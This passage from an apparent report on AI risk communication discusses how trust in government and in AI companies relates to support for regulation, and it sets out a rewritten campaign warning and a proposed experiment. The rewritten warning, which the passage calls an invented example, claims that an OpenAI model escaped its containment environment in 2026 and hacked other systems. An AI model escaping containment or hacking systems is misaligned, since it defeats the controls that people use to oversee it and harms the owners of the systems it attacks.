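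The result for trust in government is more complicated than the table suggests. By itself, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05). People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (0.50), and those who trust the companies are less keen on slowing AI (−0.41). Putting these figures into the formula for a standardized coefficient gives the link between trust in government and support for slowing AI when trust in companies is held fixed:

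(−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.21

Among people who trust AI companies equally, those who trust the government more are keener on slowing AI. Trust in AI companies works the other way, so a campaign that made people trust both more might not increase support for regulation.

Support for slowing or regulating AI may depend on whether people believe regulation can work. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government with three questions, two of which asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When they used only the third, about trusting governments, the coefficient for slowing AI fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Some liberals in the Engagious groups worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". A communicator could address both concerns by saying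 exactly what a rule requires and who would enforce it.

Trust in regulators might also soften the effect of a warning. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the paragraph about harm to society lowered acceptance of AI less among people who trusted regulators more. This pattern did not appear for the paragraphs about individual losses and ethics. The evidence is weak because the study measured trust with a single question about whether people were comfortable leaving their AI data with the central government, and counted neutral answers as trust. Only 19 people in the comparison for individual losses had low trust.

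### Whether to aim for more trust

Communicators disagree about what they should aim for. In Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, the researchers who compared news about AI with other science news argue that low trust could make people anxious and lead to hasty or overly restrictive regulation. To foster "both trust and acceptance", they recommend communicating AI's progress better by being transparent, setting realistic expectations and focusing on its benefits to society.

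Another possible aim is for trust to match how trustworthy a system or company has proved to be. Suppose people believe that a medical program gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time. Accurate information should raise their trust if the program is really right 95% of the time, and lower it if the program is right only 60% of the time. A communicator with this aim has to publicise the figure in both cases, while one who just wants more trust has a reason to publicise it only in the first.

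Aiming for acceptance and aiming for accuracy often lead to the same advice, since people on both sides favour transparency. The aims differ when honest information reduces trust, which would be a failure for someone who wants acceptance but may be a success for someone who wants accuracy.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the public's mistrust is excessive. The Brookings commentary refers to narrowing "the gap between perceived and actual risks", but the experiment behind it showed only that people trust AI advances less than other advances, and did not measure actual risks. That lower trust may be reasonable for a chatbot that offers romance. People can also trust AI too much. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that people who see AI systems as human-like may give them unwarranted authority, and that organisations may hide the human decisions behind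 these systems. The second warning is relevant to anyone who hopes a machine will be free of human faults.

Matching trust to evidence is the easier aim to defend, but it is hard to apply to AI systems that don't exist yet. The audience at Harvard left the talk with a median estimate of 70% for the chance of an existential catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate for an outcome such as human extinction was 5%. The questions were different, since the audience was judging AI developed without restraint. The talk was clearly persuasive, but nobody knows the true probability, so it's impossible to say whether it made people's beliefs more accurate.

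O'Shaughnessy and colleagues recommend emphasising trustworthy governance as strongly as trustworthy AI. This advice is useful because people who can't judge an AI system can often still check whether a regulator exists, what powers it has and whether it has used them.

### A warning rewritten for a hopeful sceptic

Suppose a campaigner wants to warn a man who distrusts AI companies but expects AI to do a great deal of good. Her first draft, an invented example, is:

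"AI could wipe out humanity. Even the people who run the big AI companies admit it. The benefits they promise are hype, and we have to stop AI now."

She could rewrite it as follows:

"AI could help doctors catch cancer earlier, and we should want that. But the companies that build it can make more money by releasing it before they finish checking that it's safe. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked others. Independent inspectors should test the most powerful systems before release, and companies should have to report incidents like this one."

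| Change | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accept that AI has benefits | He believes in them and may ignore someone who denies them | O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that hopes had little influence on support for regulation. No experiment here tests the change itself |
| Replace the company heads with an incident | He distrusts the company heads | Engagious found this more persuasive, but without random assignment |
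| Give the companies' motive for rushing | It directs his attention to the people he already distrusts | Surveys that support the targeted-distrust view, but no experiment |
| Replace extinction with a nearer danger | He can picture it more easily | Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk mobilised people least |
| Ask for specific checks and not a halt | A halt would cost him the benefits he hopes for | Participants in the Engagious groups supported specific safeguards |

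Good news about AI may slightly reduce support for regulation, so it is probably best to mention the benefits briefly. If the campaigner thinks that extinction is the main danger, she should be honest and say so. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that this would not make her listener care less about other harms. She could mention extinction after the incident, following the order that Engagious recommends: present problems, the incident, future catastrophes, and finally regulation.

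A randomised experiment could test all five changes at once. For each participant, the researchers would include or omit each change at random, with equal probability, giving 32 possible versions. About half of the participants would see any given change, so the whole sample would help to estimate its effect. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 3,100 people. Participants would rate AI's benefits, its risks and their support for safeguards separately, to show whether a version increased support for safeguards without lowering hopes for AI.

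The researchers would need a much larger experiment to show that the rewritten warning particularly suits people who distrust AI companies. They would have to compare its effect on those people with its effect on everyone else. If the two groups were the same size and the effects differed by 0.1 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 12,500 people, four times as many, to have the same chance of detecting the difference.
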